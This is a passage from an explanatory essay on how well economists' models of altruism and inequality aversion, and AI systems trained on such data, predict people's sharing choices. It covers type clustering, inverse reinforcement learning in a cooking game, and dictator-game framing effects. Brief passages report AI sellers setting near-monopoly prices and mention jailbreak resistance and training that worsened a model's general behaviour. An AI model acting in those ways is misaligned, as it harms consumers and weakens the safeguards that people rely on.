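Students may not be typical of the wider population. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. It used a clustering algorithm to group people directly by their choices, without assuming a utility function. The researcher sets how far a person may be from the centre of their group, and the algorithm determines how many groups are needed.

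Three groups again gave the best balance between simplicity and accuracy, and the same three appeared in all four of their data sets:

- **Inequality-averse people** (45–53%) pay to help those who have less and also pay to reduce the payoff of those who have more.
- **Altruistic people** (30–42%) pay to help those who have less, but don't pay to bring down those who have more.
- **Predominantly selfish people** (10–24%) mostly maximise their own payoff.

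The number of groups is the same as in the student sample, but the groups are different. About half of this broader public would pay to make a richer person poorer, compared with about a tenth of the Zurich students, and there is a selfish group, which the student sample lacked. Age and education probably account for some of the difference. Bruhin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality than others, and another in which about two-thirds of 3,500 people in a German panel disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. The methods also differ, so a person who helps only when it is very cheap may count as a moderate altruist in one study and as predominantly selfish in the other.

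This difference matters more than the number of types when training an AI system on such data. If the housing association's software started from the student estimates, it would predict that few tenants would object to a neighbour getting more than they do, and it might be wrong about half the tenants in the building.

Fehr and colleagues also compared several ways of predicting choices they had not used for estimation. With one pair of weights for each group, they predicted between 66.5% and 72.5% of these choices exactly. Separate weights for each person did about as well, at 67.9% to 70.4%. Boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, reproduced at least 96.8% of the choices they were trained on but predicted at most 33% of the new ones, so they had learned little about the trade-offs behind people's choices.

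Selfish people are a minority in both samples. Fehr and Charness likewise conclude in their 2025 literature review, *Social Preferences*, that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference.

### Seven numbers for each person

Stanley and colleagues estimated a separate set of numbers for each of 73 undergraduates, rather than sorting them into types. The students played in groups of four to eight and took turns choosing between two pairs of payoffs and predicting what someone else would choose. Each student gave about 120 responses, roughly half of them choices. The payoffs were points, and the students received course credit instead of money. They had eight seconds for each response and knew how likely they were to meet the same person again.

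Of the 526 formulas that Stanley and colleagues compared, this one came first:

utility = self-interest × (own gain)^p + altruism × (other's gain)^q − envy × (amount behind)^r − guilt × (amount ahead)^r

The gains are relative to the other option. The formula has seven numbers to estimate, four weights and three powers. Charness and Rabin's formula came 268th and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd. (The comparison was a little unfair to Charness and Rabin, because Stanley and colleagues did not let the weight on the other person's payoff go below zero.)

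The ranking used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each number a formula needs. But the published scores count the seven numbers only once, although each student has their own seven, which makes 511. If we count them all, simpler formulas score better. Under the Akaike criterion, which has a smaller penalty of 2 points per number, the best four-number formula would score 5,899 and the seven-number formula 6,073, where lower is better. Under the Bayesian criterion, a formula with two or three numbers would score best. The four-number formula has a single term for inequality, so it can't distinguish guilt from envy.

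Stanley and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated players whose formula they knew. They report in the text that it needs more than 76 games per player to find the right formula, but a figure caption gives 16, which was not among the numbers of games they tried. The 120 responses exceed both numbers. However, the test focused on players who followed the seven-number formula. It therefore shows that the procedure can find a complicated formula when that formula is true, but provides less evidence about whether it would choose a simple formula when the true one is simple.

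A second simulation tested how accurately each player's seven numbers could be estimated from 60 choices. The correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt. For two of the three powers, it was below 0.4. Group averages are more reliable, but the estimates of an individual student's guilt or powers could easily be inaccurate.

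### Is a stranger worth a ninth as much?

The best-known result is that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This is the average of the individual ratios for only 30 of the 73 students, after excluding those with a negative weight on either payoff. People with very little altruism can raise this average a lot. For example, someone who puts a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff and 0.02 on a stranger's has a ratio of 30. For the same 30 students, the weight on their own payoff averaged 75.5% of the two weights combined, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

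Both ratios also leave out guilt, which makes people care about a stranger who has less. The average weights of all 73 students were 0.68 for self-interest, 0.05 for altruism, 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt. We can translate these into the two-weight formula if we ignore the powers. When a student is ahead, one more point for the other person adds 0.05 through altruism and 0.26 through less guilt, or 0.31 in total. One more point for the student adds 0.68 − 0.26 = 0.42. The student's β is 0.31/(0.31 + 0.42), or about 0.42. The same calculation gives an α of about 0.04.

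So the average student gave a poorer stranger's points nearly three-quarters as much weight as their own, and a richer stranger's points hardly any. Bruhin and colleagues' average student showed the same pattern, with weights of 0.25 for poorer strangers and 0.09 for richer ones. Because the two studies used different payoffs, rewards and formulas, their agreement is fairly good evidence that students care much more about poorer strangers than about richer ones.

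### Guilt, envy and spite

Stanley and colleagues also found that guilt exceeded envy, on average and in 68% of the students. Fehr and Schmidt assumed the opposite, and most earlier estimates agree with them. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the usual result arose partly because earlier studies left out altruism or used games that could not separate it from a dislike of inequality.

But the two motives are also hard to separate in their own formula. Without the powers, one can lower self-interest and guilt by some amount, raise altruism and envy by the same amount, and every prediction stays the same:

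| | Self-interest | Altruism | Envy | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated averages | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Same predictions without powers | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

In the second row, envy exceeds guilt and self-interest is less than three times altruism. Because both rows give a β of 0.42 and an α of 0.04, the choice between them depends on the powers, which the simulations recovered least accurately.

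Stanley and colleagues checked their result with two simpler agents whose formulas had no exponents. The agent with more guilt than envy fitted the students' choices better when the researchers assumed high self-interest and low altruism, and the agent with more envy than guilt fitted better when they assumed the reverse. We would expect this from the table. It doesn't establish which combination is right, because the assumed levels of self-interest and altruism came from the seven-number formula.

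The same problem affects the finding that a third of the students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. Stanley and colleagues interpret this as spite and conclude that malice towards strangers is not rare. But a student with an altruism of −0.1 and a guilt of 0.3 would still help anyone who had less than them. Estimates for people who hardly care either way will also sometimes be negative by chance. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have been punishing each other, since they might meet again. They are right that strategy can't explain the 11% who put a negative weight on their own payoff, but the eight seconds per choice and the lack of money at stake might explain that result.

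Other studies provide good evidence that some people will pay to make others worse off. The behindness-averse students in Bruhin and colleagues' study did so with real money, as did half of the Swiss public, but mainly when the other person had more. The negative altruism estimates don't establish whether a third of people would harm a stranger who has less.

### What people expect of each other

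The predictions let Stanley and colleagues estimate what students believed about others before the students saw them choose. Students correctly expected self-interest to outweigh altruism. But they expected an envy of 0.20 and a guilt of −0.04, meaning they thought strangers would mind being behind and slightly enjoy being ahead. In the two-weight formula, these beliefs correspond to a β of about 0.19 and an α of about −0.09, compared with 0.42 and 0.04 for the actual choosers. Students underestimated how much others would care about them, both when those others were ahead and when they were behind.

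Participants' own weights had almost no correlation with the weights they expected others to have, so they did not simply assume that others were like themselves. Asking people what others want would therefore be a poor substitute for observing their choices.

### Types or a continuum?

Stanley and colleagues argue that people represent one another's motives as positions on a continuous scale. This need not contradict the finding that three types are enough, because their evidence comes from a separate experiment about beliefs. In that experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. The characters were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic.

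A model that spread probability over a fine grid of possible weights predicted the participants' guesses much better than any of more than 15,000 models that allowed only a few types (its error score was 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of them). A model that started with exactly the four types that existed did worst of all, because the participants couldn't have known these types in advance. The experiment shows that observers can revise their opinion of someone gradually, but not how preferences are distributed among the people they observe, so the two studies answer different questions.

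A successful three-type model also doesn't show that people come in three kinds. Suppose again that strong altruists are generous 70% of the time and moderate altruists 30%, and that Anna is generous in 55 of 100 similar games. She is close to the midpoint between the types, yet her choices are almost 5,000 times as likely for a strong altruist as for a moderate one. With this many choices per person, the model will assign nearly everyone to a type with high probability, even if people are spread evenly between the types.

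A model that sorts people into types can also predict well when there are no real gaps between the groups. An estimate for one person partly reflects randomness in that person's choices, and averaging over a group cancels much of this noise. That could explain why three pairs of weights predicted the Swiss public's choices about as well as a separate pair for each person. To find out whether the gaps exist, researchers would have to compare the three-type model with one that also lets people vary within each type.

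The housing association's software could use both descriptions. For a tenant who has made only a few choices, the average of the most likely type is probably a better guess than an individual estimate. As the tenant makes more choices, the software can rely less on the type and more on the tenant's own record, just as Bayesian updating gradually reduces the influence of the prior.

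## Can an AI system pick up people's altruism by observation and apply it in new situations?

Carrying a neighbour's shopping upstairs takes many small actions, unlike a dictator game, which consists of a single decision. Inverse reinforcement learning can handle such sequences, and Oliveira and colleagues used it to learn how readily people help in a simple video game. Their agents reproduced a difference between two groups of players, but the researchers did not test whether the agents could predict what those players would do elsewhere. Others have tried something similar with language models, with mixed results.

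### Learning a reward from a path

Oliveira and colleagues based their experiment on *Overcooked*, a commercial game in which players run a kitchen against the clock. In their version, two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The player's chef works close to the onions, while the other chef has to walk much further to get one. The player can take each onion to their own pot or leave it on the "cooperation bridge", a counter between the kitchens where the other chef can collect it.

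Inverse reinforcement learning describes such a game in four terms:

- A state is a snapshot of the game, including where the chefs are and what they are holding.
- An action is a single move, such as taking a step or putting down an onion.
- Features are numbers that describe a state. One of them is 1 if there is an onion on the bridge and 0 if there isn't.
- The reward function turns the features into a single number, which represents how much the player values being in that state.

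A step towards the bridge is worth nothing in itself, and the player takes it only because of what comes later. The algorithm therefore has to explain whole paths. In the version that Oliveira and colleagues used, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of a path depends on R, the total reward along it:

P(path) = e^R(path) / (sum of e^R over all possible paths)

If moves have predictable effects, this is the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, applied to paths instead of single options.

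Suppose there are only two paths, one to the pot and one to the bridge, and players take 84 of every 100 onions to the pot and 16 to the bridge, which is about the split in the experiment. If the algorithm starts with a reward of 0 for both paths, it predicts 50 onions at each place. That is 34 too few for the pot and 34 too many for the bridge, so it raises the pot's reward and lowers the bridge's. It continues until the predicted numbers match the observed ones, which happens when the pot's reward is higher than the bridge's by ln(84/16), or about 1.66.

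The real game has far too many paths to list. The algorithm therefore repeats four steps:

1. Take the current reward function, which is arbitrary at first.
2. Train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much of this reward as possible.
3. Work out how often this agent would be in each state.
4. Compare this with how often the human players were in each state. Raise the reward of states that the agent visits too rarely, and lower the reward of states that it visits too often.

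The two-path example also shows that data from one task may not be enough to predict what a person will do in another. Rewards of 1.66 for the pot and 0 for the bridge explain the choices exactly as well as rewards of 10 and 8.34, because only the difference matters. Both pairs give the same predictions as long as every onion has to go to one place or the other. But suppose the player can now also put the onion down and rest, for a reward of 5. With the first pair of rewards, the formula predicts that they will rest 96% of the time, and with the second pair, less than 1% of the time.

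### The onion-soup experiment

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 US adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

Each participant played three 60-second rounds and earned 10 points for every soup, which took three onions. Participants did not know that the other chef was a computer program. Whenever this chef walked past the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help.

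The store never ran out of onions, so a player who helped lost only a few seconds and the points they could have earned in that time. Helping didn't reduce their pay, because participants received 2 dollars for about ten minutes however many soups they delivered. Anna, by contrast, gave up 3 real euros in the dictator game. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if players were paid for each soup.

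In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. In the second round, everyone moved to the worse kitchen. Half played with a program that passed them onions, and the other half played with one that never did. When they returned to the better kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, and the others did not. Latino and White participants no longer differed significantly in that round.

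The algorithm learned only from 2,958 paths in the first round. Each path ran from picking up an onion to putting it down, and 476 ended at the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on the pooled data from the Latino participants and another on the pooled data from the White participants. For comparison, they trained a third agent only on paths that ended at the bridge and a fourth only on paths that ended at the pot.

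### What the reward function contained

The researchers described each state with 18 numbers. Fourteen gave the position of the player's chef, the direction it faced and its progress along the shortest route to the stove. The other four recorded whether there were onions on the bridge, in the player's pot, in the player's hands and in the other chef's hands. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward.

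Onions in the player's own pot had a high value in the reward functions learned from both groups. If we set this value to 1, an onion held by the other chef was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. An onion on the bridge also had a higher value in the Latino group's function.

These numbers can't be compared with the weights from dictator games, because an onion in somebody's hands and an onion in a pot are not amounts of the same good. A value of 0.27 for the other chef against 1 for oneself would give the other chef 21% of the total weight, and 0.08 would give them 7%. Both would be believable values of β, but the ratios can't be read that way. The 18 numbers also leave out the two scores, the time left and the call for help, although players could see all of these on the screen. The reward function therefore can't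 represent a player who helps only when asked, or only while ahead, and it has nothing that corresponds to the difference between α and β.

Oliveira and colleagues next tested the reward functions in six new kitchens, where they had moved the chefs, counters or onion stores so that helping took more or less effort. They divided the average reward per step on the way to the bridge by the average reward per step on the way to the pot. This ratio was higher for the Latino-trained agent in all six kitchens. It describes the reward function, not how often anyone shares, and no people played in the new kitchens.

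### From onions to money

The more ambitious test used money instead of onions. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At each of 100 time steps, both pay expenses of 1 unit, or sometimes 2. Every 6 to 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the second receives only 2. At each step, the first agent decides whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit.

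To carry the learned values over, Oliveira and colleagues manually classed "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource". The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which it had any money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 if the other agent had any. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out. After training, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent. Both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had no money left.

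We can roughly work out why. One unit of money covers about one step's expenses for either agent. Staying solvent for a step is worth about 2 to the agent, because it earns a reward of 1 and avoids a penalty of 1. The agent should therefore give a unit away only if its chance of needing that unit later is below about 4% when the other's solvency is worth 0.08 to it, or below about 13% when it is worth 0.27. The risk is that low mainly when the agent has plenty of money.

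The direction of this result was predictable without the simulation. If two agents have both learned the task perfectly and differ only in how much reward they get while the other player has money, the agent that gets more cannot leave that player without money for longer than the other agent does. Otherwise, at least one agent would do better by switching to the other's strategy. The difference between the groups in the money task therefore follows from the two values and the way the researchers matched the features. The simulation adds an estimate of the size of that difference, but nobody can compare the estimate with human behaviour because no people played the money task.

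Oliveira and colleagues could have matched the two tasks differently and produced a different agent. For example, they could have translated "onion on bridge", which the Latino group also valued more, as "I have just given something". An agent with this reward would donate to someone richer than itself, while an agent rewarded for the other's solvency would not, because in the money task a balance of 1 counts as much as a balance of 50. We can't tell from the kitchen data which translation is right, since players would put onions on the bridge whether they wanted the other chef to have them or simply enjoyed giving.

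Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They call the study a proof of concept, warn that hand-made features can introduce bias, and propose having Latino and White participants play the money task. They write that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people did not behave as the agents predict. The study establishes only that a reward function can be carried from one task to another. A program that merely copied the players' movements could not do this, because those movements can't be applied to a decision about a salary.

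### Two groups, three hundred people

Each agent learned from the average behaviour of a group, but people within the groups differed far more than the groups did. The gap between the group averages was 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, puts the difference at 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing had followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. (It didn't quite, because many people shared little or nothing.) The earlier version also reports that gender, age, ethnic group and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

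Some of the gap between the groups may not be cultural. Men shared more than women, and they made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. The article describes the gender effect as "about 10% more" and as twice the size of the group effect. If this means that men shared 0.1 more onions per soup, the groups' gender make-up accounts for about a quarter of the gap. If it means 0.2 more, gender make-up accounts for about half. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, but the algorithm learned from paths that were not adjusted for gender, so the values of 0.27 and 0.08 probably include some of the difference between men and women.

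A housing association that used such an agent would be guessing about each tenant from their ethnic group, with accuracy only slightly better than chance. The same algorithm could in principle learn a reward function for each person, but 300 people produced fewer than ten paths each in the first round. A person who carried ten onions and shared two might typically share anywhere from 5% to 50%.

### An assistant that was selfish only with dollars

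Language models can avoid the need for hand-made features, because they can apply a description such as "generous" to onions, money or anything else. Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Social Contract AI* with GPT-4, then the leading model. They simulated groups of players in the ultimatum game and gave each player a fixed instruction, such as to be selfish or altruistic when making offers. An AI assistant had to infer the instruction by watching and taking part.

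The assistant's estimate was a written policy instead of a set of weights. After each round of games, one copy of GPT-4 read the record and rewrote the policy, and other copies played the next round using only that policy. This worked well with the original games. Selfish players offered nothing and altruistic players offered everything, and after a single revision the assistant's offers were close to theirs. When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the simulations produced a selfish assistant and about 20% an altruistic one, so no single assistant represented the mixed group.

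Fränken and colleagues then asked an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars to divide grams of medicine instead, leaving the rest of its instructions unchanged. Its offers moved strongly towards its starting tendency, which the researchers had set to altruistic. Using much larger amounts of money than in training had a similar effect. The assistant also learned more slowly when players' manners did not match their offers, for example when altruistic players were rude.

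By the standard of the simulation, the assistant failed, because the players' instruction made no exception for medicine. It is less clear that a system observing real people should act differently from the assistant. Many people who would keep 10 euros from a stranger would not keep a stranger's medicine, and assuming that they would might be the worse mistake. Simulated players can't settle this, because they do only what they are told. The source of the assistant's offers is more worrying than the offers themselves. When the evidence no longer fit the case, the assistant acted on a tendency that nobody had observed in the players.

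### Instructions with numbers in them

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o a short instruction with scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, efficiency (wanting the largest total) and dislike of inequality. They then searched for three sets of scores that would make a mixed group of three AI agents choose as people had in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. They measured the error as the average gap, across the games, between the share of people and the share of AI agents who picked an option.

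They tested the tuned agents on two more sets of games. In the first set, also from Charness and Rabin, one player either takes a fixed division or lets a second player choose between two other divisions. The second set had eight new games in which one person decides for themselves and two others. 494 people played these new games for small bonuses.

| Games | Error without tuning | Error after tuning |
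|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games (used for tuning) | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Manning and Horton also repeated the search with three irrelevant traits: fondness for the television series *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. No combination of these scores brought the agents closer to people's choices in the six dictator games, and in the new three-player games the error was 0.26, the same as without tuning. So having three numbers to adjust does not by itself explain the improvement.

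But the untuned model is a weak baseline, because it chose the same option almost every time in games where people were divided. We calculated from the published human results that guessing an even split between the options in every two-stage game would give an error of 0.21 for the first player and 0.27 for the second. The tuned agents do clearly better than this guess for the second player but only slightly better for the first. The untuned model does far worse than the guess for the first player.

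In the three-player games, guessing an even split might have done as well as the tuned agents. People were unanimous in one game, where the guess would be off by 0.5. *General Social Agents* reports that they were fairly evenly divided in the other seven. If their choices in those seven were on average within 16 percentage points of an even split, the guess would match the tuned agents' error of 0.21.

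The improvement was much smaller in the games that were really new. Charness and Rabin's results have been public since 2002, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which could have made the older games easier. Adding a third player also raises the question of whether small gains for two people matter more than a large loss for one, and the three scores don't cover this.

The scores are hard to interpret as anyone's preferences. One of the three agents has the maximum score for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, and another has low scores on everything. Together the agents imitate a crowd's choices, but they don't show how any particular person would choose.

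### Training a model on a formula

Fränken and colleagues partly created the pull towards a built-in tendency in their simulation, but language models also have such tendencies without anyone setting them. Fränken and colleagues mention that GPT-4 leaned towards fair offers unless told otherwise. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu had GPT-4o play prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games that economists had earlier used to estimate people's preferences. They measured its envy at 0.18, close to the human figure of 0.16, and its guilt at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people.

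If we read the guilt parameter as the weight a player puts on the other person's payoff when ahead, GPT-4o would split the money evenly in an ordinary dictator game. It would pay about two euros to give a poorer person one more euro, while people would pay about 32 cents. Yet GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, so its fairness looks more like a fixed pattern than a trade-off. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that models trained to reason step by step, such as o3-mini, came closer to maximising their own payoff.

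Such a tendency acts like a prior that nobody chose. If the housing association asked a language model to infer from a few observations how its tenants would share repairs, the answer would depend on the model's tendency as well as the tenants' behavior. A newer model could give a different answer from the same observations.

Lu and colleagues tried to replace GPT-4o's tendency with a preference of their choice. They defined two utility functions, one that counts only the agent's own payoff and another that adds a moral term for acting as one would want everybody to act, an idea that goes back to Kant. For many versions of the games, they computed the best action under each function and wrote out the reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o by continuing its training on a few hundred of these examples. Instructing the model to be selfish or moral had changed its choices only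 modestly, but after fine-tuning, the preferences estimated from its choices moved towards the function used to produce the examples.

These functions describe idealised characters. Lu and colleagues did not fit them to anyone's choices, and used the human estimates only for comparison. The study therefore provides little evidence about learning altruism from people, but it does test the later step of getting a system to act on a given formula in situations that look nothing like the original games.

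One such situation was a market in which two AI sellers repeatedly set prices. When the instructions favoured high profits, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly. The self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the self-interested version as settling at the monopoly price. When the instructions encouraged competition, the moral version went well below the competitive price. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, the self-interested and moral versions both preferred to save more lives, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk. The moral version's judgements were closer to people's than those of the original or the self-interested version.

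Fine-tuning also had effects that neither formula predicts, since both deal only with payoffs in two-person games. Chen and colleagues report that the moral version's score for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) rose from 0.22 to 0.84. This may be welcome, but the training evidently changed more than the weights in the formula, and other side effects could be harmful. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model to write insecure code worsened its behaviour in general.

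### What a convincing test would look like

None of the four studies followed the same people from the task in which a system observed them to a new one. *General Social Agents* came closest, with human data on both sides, but from different people. Without such data, a system's behaviour in a new task can be consistent and sensible and still have little to do with the people it learned from. (People may themselves be inconsistent between settings, in which case even a perfect estimate from the first task would predict the second one badly.)

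To test this properly, the housing association could ask 200 tenants to play dictator games for money and, some weeks later, have each of them divide actual repairs between their own building and the one next door. Before the tenants divide the repairs, the software's developers would have to record a prediction for each tenant. They would also have to decide by then how the terms of the game translate into the new task, for example whether a tenant with a leaking roof counts as being behind. If they could choose the translation after seeing the results, they could count almost any outcome as a success.

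Predictions for individuals would show whether the system had learned anything beyond the average. If it predicted that Anna would give up more than her neighbour Carl, and was right about such pairs 61% of the time, it would be doing no better than someone who knew only a group average like that in the onion game. Its predictions should also be more accurate than assuming that everyone splits the repairs equally, assuming that everyone does what the average tenant did, or using the language model's predictions without any data about the tenants. This last comparison would separate what the system learned by observation from what the language model could already predict.

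A single new task could still be a lucky or an unlucky choice. Manning and Horton address this well in another part of their work, on strategic reasoning rather than sharing. They defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random, and had thousands of people play them months after building their AI agents. On average, the tuned agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to what people did as the untuned model did. Because the games were a random sample, this figure holds for the whole family, though not for games outside it.

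Researchers could define a similar family of sharing problems that vary in the good, the recipient, the need and the number of people affected. The problems should include goods like medicine, where people may well make different trade-offs than they do with money. We could hardly expect a system that had only seen people divide euros to predict these choices correctly, but it should report low confidence. The test should therefore also score the confidence the system reports for each prediction, because a housing association can ask its tenants about a case if it knows the prediction is uncertain.

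## How far do people's choices depend on the setting of the game?

A system trained on how people divide euros may mispredict how they divide medicine. People's choices can also change a great deal when the good is still money and the amounts are the same. Economists found this by changing small details of the dictator game, such as where the money comes from or whether the receiver ever learns that there was a game. In several of these experiments, generous choices fell by half or more. The two-weight formula and its relatives depend only on payoffs, so they predict that most of these changes make no difference.

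### Adding an option to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) paired students at the University of Maryland and gave each student 5 dollars, plus another 5 to the dictator in each pair. In the first version of the game, dictators could pass up to 5 dollars to the receiver. In the second, they could also take 1 dollar from the receiver, and in the third, up to 5. The fourth was the same as the third, except that both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Each student played only one version.

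| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Can take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose Anna passes 1 dollar in the first version, so she prefers (9, 6) to (10, 5). Both divisions are still available in the second version. If she ranks payoffs in a fixed order, she will either pass the dollar again or choose the new option, (11, 4). The usual formulas also rule out the new option, because someone who would rather give away her tenth dollar than keep it would not take an eleventh from the other player. They therefore predict that about 71% of dictators should still have given something.

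The two-weight formula also fails for the dictators who gave nothing. It implies that their β is below 0.5 and that they should therefore take the extra dollar. In the second version, 30 dictators gave nothing, but the published averages imply that only about ten of them took the dollar. The others stopped at zero, which has no special status in a formula that depends only on payoffs.

A stricter test is less decisive. If each person has a fixed ranking of payoffs, however odd, adding an option can only make people switch to that option, so the share of dictators who choose exactly zero should not rise. It rose from 29% to about 43%, but with so few dictators this could be chance.

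Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, reports a similar reversal when dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. He considers two explanations. The first is that people judge an option against the alternatives, so giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous option but decent when they could have taken money. The second is that participants look for clues about what the experimenter wants, and a game in which they can only give is a fairly strong clue. Bardsley thinks his data favour the second explanation, which would make much of the giving an artefact of the experiment. Zhang and Ortmann's re-analysis suggests that the effect itself is robust.

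In these experiments, the option to take also made new payoffs possible. A later experiment kept the possible final payoffs the same and varied only how much the dictator had to take to reach them. Receivers tended to end up with more when dictators had to take more, although a formula based only on final payoffs predicts no difference.

The menu of options influences even people who have no money at stake. In one experiment, spectators decided whether to redistribute money between two other people. When the researchers made "no redistribution" a more prominent option, the share who chose it rose from 12% to 38%.

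### Earned money

List's third and fourth versions of the dictator game had the same options and payoffs, so a formula based only on payoffs must predict the same choices in both. In the fourth version, where both players had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and 13 of 47 took anything. The receiver's average loss was $1.00, down from $2.48 in the third version.

In an experiment published in 2002, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had dictators earn money by answering quiz questions, then divide it with a receiver who had done nothing. At least 70% of dictators gave nothing when they had earned the money, compared with fewer than a fifth when it was a windfall. The share giving nothing rose to about 95% when the money was earned and the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice.

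In List's experiment, earning money made people take less, so we can't conclude that it makes them selfish. Both results make sense if people think that earned money belongs to whoever earned it. In other experiments, dictators were more generous when they divided money that the receiver had earned, sometimes passing on more than half. The housing association's repair budget comes from rent, which tenants pay out of their wages. A β estimated from windfalls might therefore be too high for tenants who think of the budget as their own money, and too low for those who think of it as their neighbours'.

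### Looking away

Dictators can also avoid finding out what their choice does to the receiver. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators a choice between A, which paid the dictator 6 and the receiver 1, and B, which paid each of them 5. According to Larson and Capra (2009), who repeated the experiment, 74% chose B.

In a second version, dictators saw that they would get 6 dollars from A and 5 from B, but not what the receiver would get. The receiver's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A paid (6, 5) and B paid (5, 1). Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 37% of dictators chose B.

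We can use the two-weight formula to work out who should click. A dictator prefers (5, 5) to (6, 1) if β is above 0.2. Without clicking, the better choice is A, which scores 6 − 3β on average. A dictator with a β above 0.2 who clicks will choose B if the payoffs are (6, 1) and (5, 5), and A if the recipient's payoffs are swapped. This averages 5.5 − 0.5β, which is higher than 6 − 3β exactly when β is above 0.2. So every dictator who would choose B in the open version should click and choose B again if the payoffs are (6, 1) and (5, 5), and the share choosing B in that case should stay at 74%.

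The difference would have a large effect on an estimate of β. If an algorithm recorded only the payoffs that each dictator brought about and fitted a single β to the pooled data, with a noise scale of 1, it would get 0.41 from the open version and 0.09 from the hidden one.

Larson and Capra suspected that some people had not clicked because clicking took effort and delayed their payment. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payoffs and one that did not, and every dictator had to open one of them. They also arranged the payments so that nobody could find out what a dictator had chosen. The share choosing (5, 5) still fell from 78% to 22%, but that is a drop from about seven of nine dictators to about two of nine. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.057, so the replication would be weak evidence by itself.

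*Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, has since combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. According to Vu and Molho's summary in *Reluctant altruism*, 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 16 percentage points less common when it was hidden, less than half the original drop of 37 points. A separate experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries found a gap of 20 points.

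Some people who avoid the information seem to be inattentive rather than looking for an excuse. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which people ignored others' payoffs even when their own earnings did not depend on the choice, and another in which far fewer people stayed uninformed when they had to ask to. But people who sought out the information were more generous than people who received it automatically. We would expect this if many of those who looked wanted to do the right thing, and many of those who did not look would have felt obliged to give if they had looked.

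### Leaving quietly

Some dictators will even pay to avoid the game. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked students how they would divide 10 dollars with someone else in the room. Then, before the receivers had heard about the game, the researchers offered the dictators 9 dollars to leave instead. If a dictator accepted, the receiver would get nothing and never learn about the game. Over two studies, 20 of 61 dictators accepted.

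This choice is a problem for the usual formulas, because leaving results in (9, 0). A dictator who cares only about money could have chosen (10, 0), and one who cares at all about the receiver could have chosen (9, 1). In the two-weight formula, (10, 0) scores higher than (9, 0) if β is below 1, and (9, 1) scores higher than (9, 0) if β is above 0. Every β meets at least one of these conditions, so leaving is never the best choice under this formula.

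Dana and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the 20 exits: that they were choice noise, as an algorithm might assume, and that some students will accept any offer an experimenter makes. They ran a private version in which receivers would get any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for an earlier task, so leaving no longer affected what the receiver knew. Only 1 of 24 dictators left, compared with 9 of 21 in the ordinary version they also ran.

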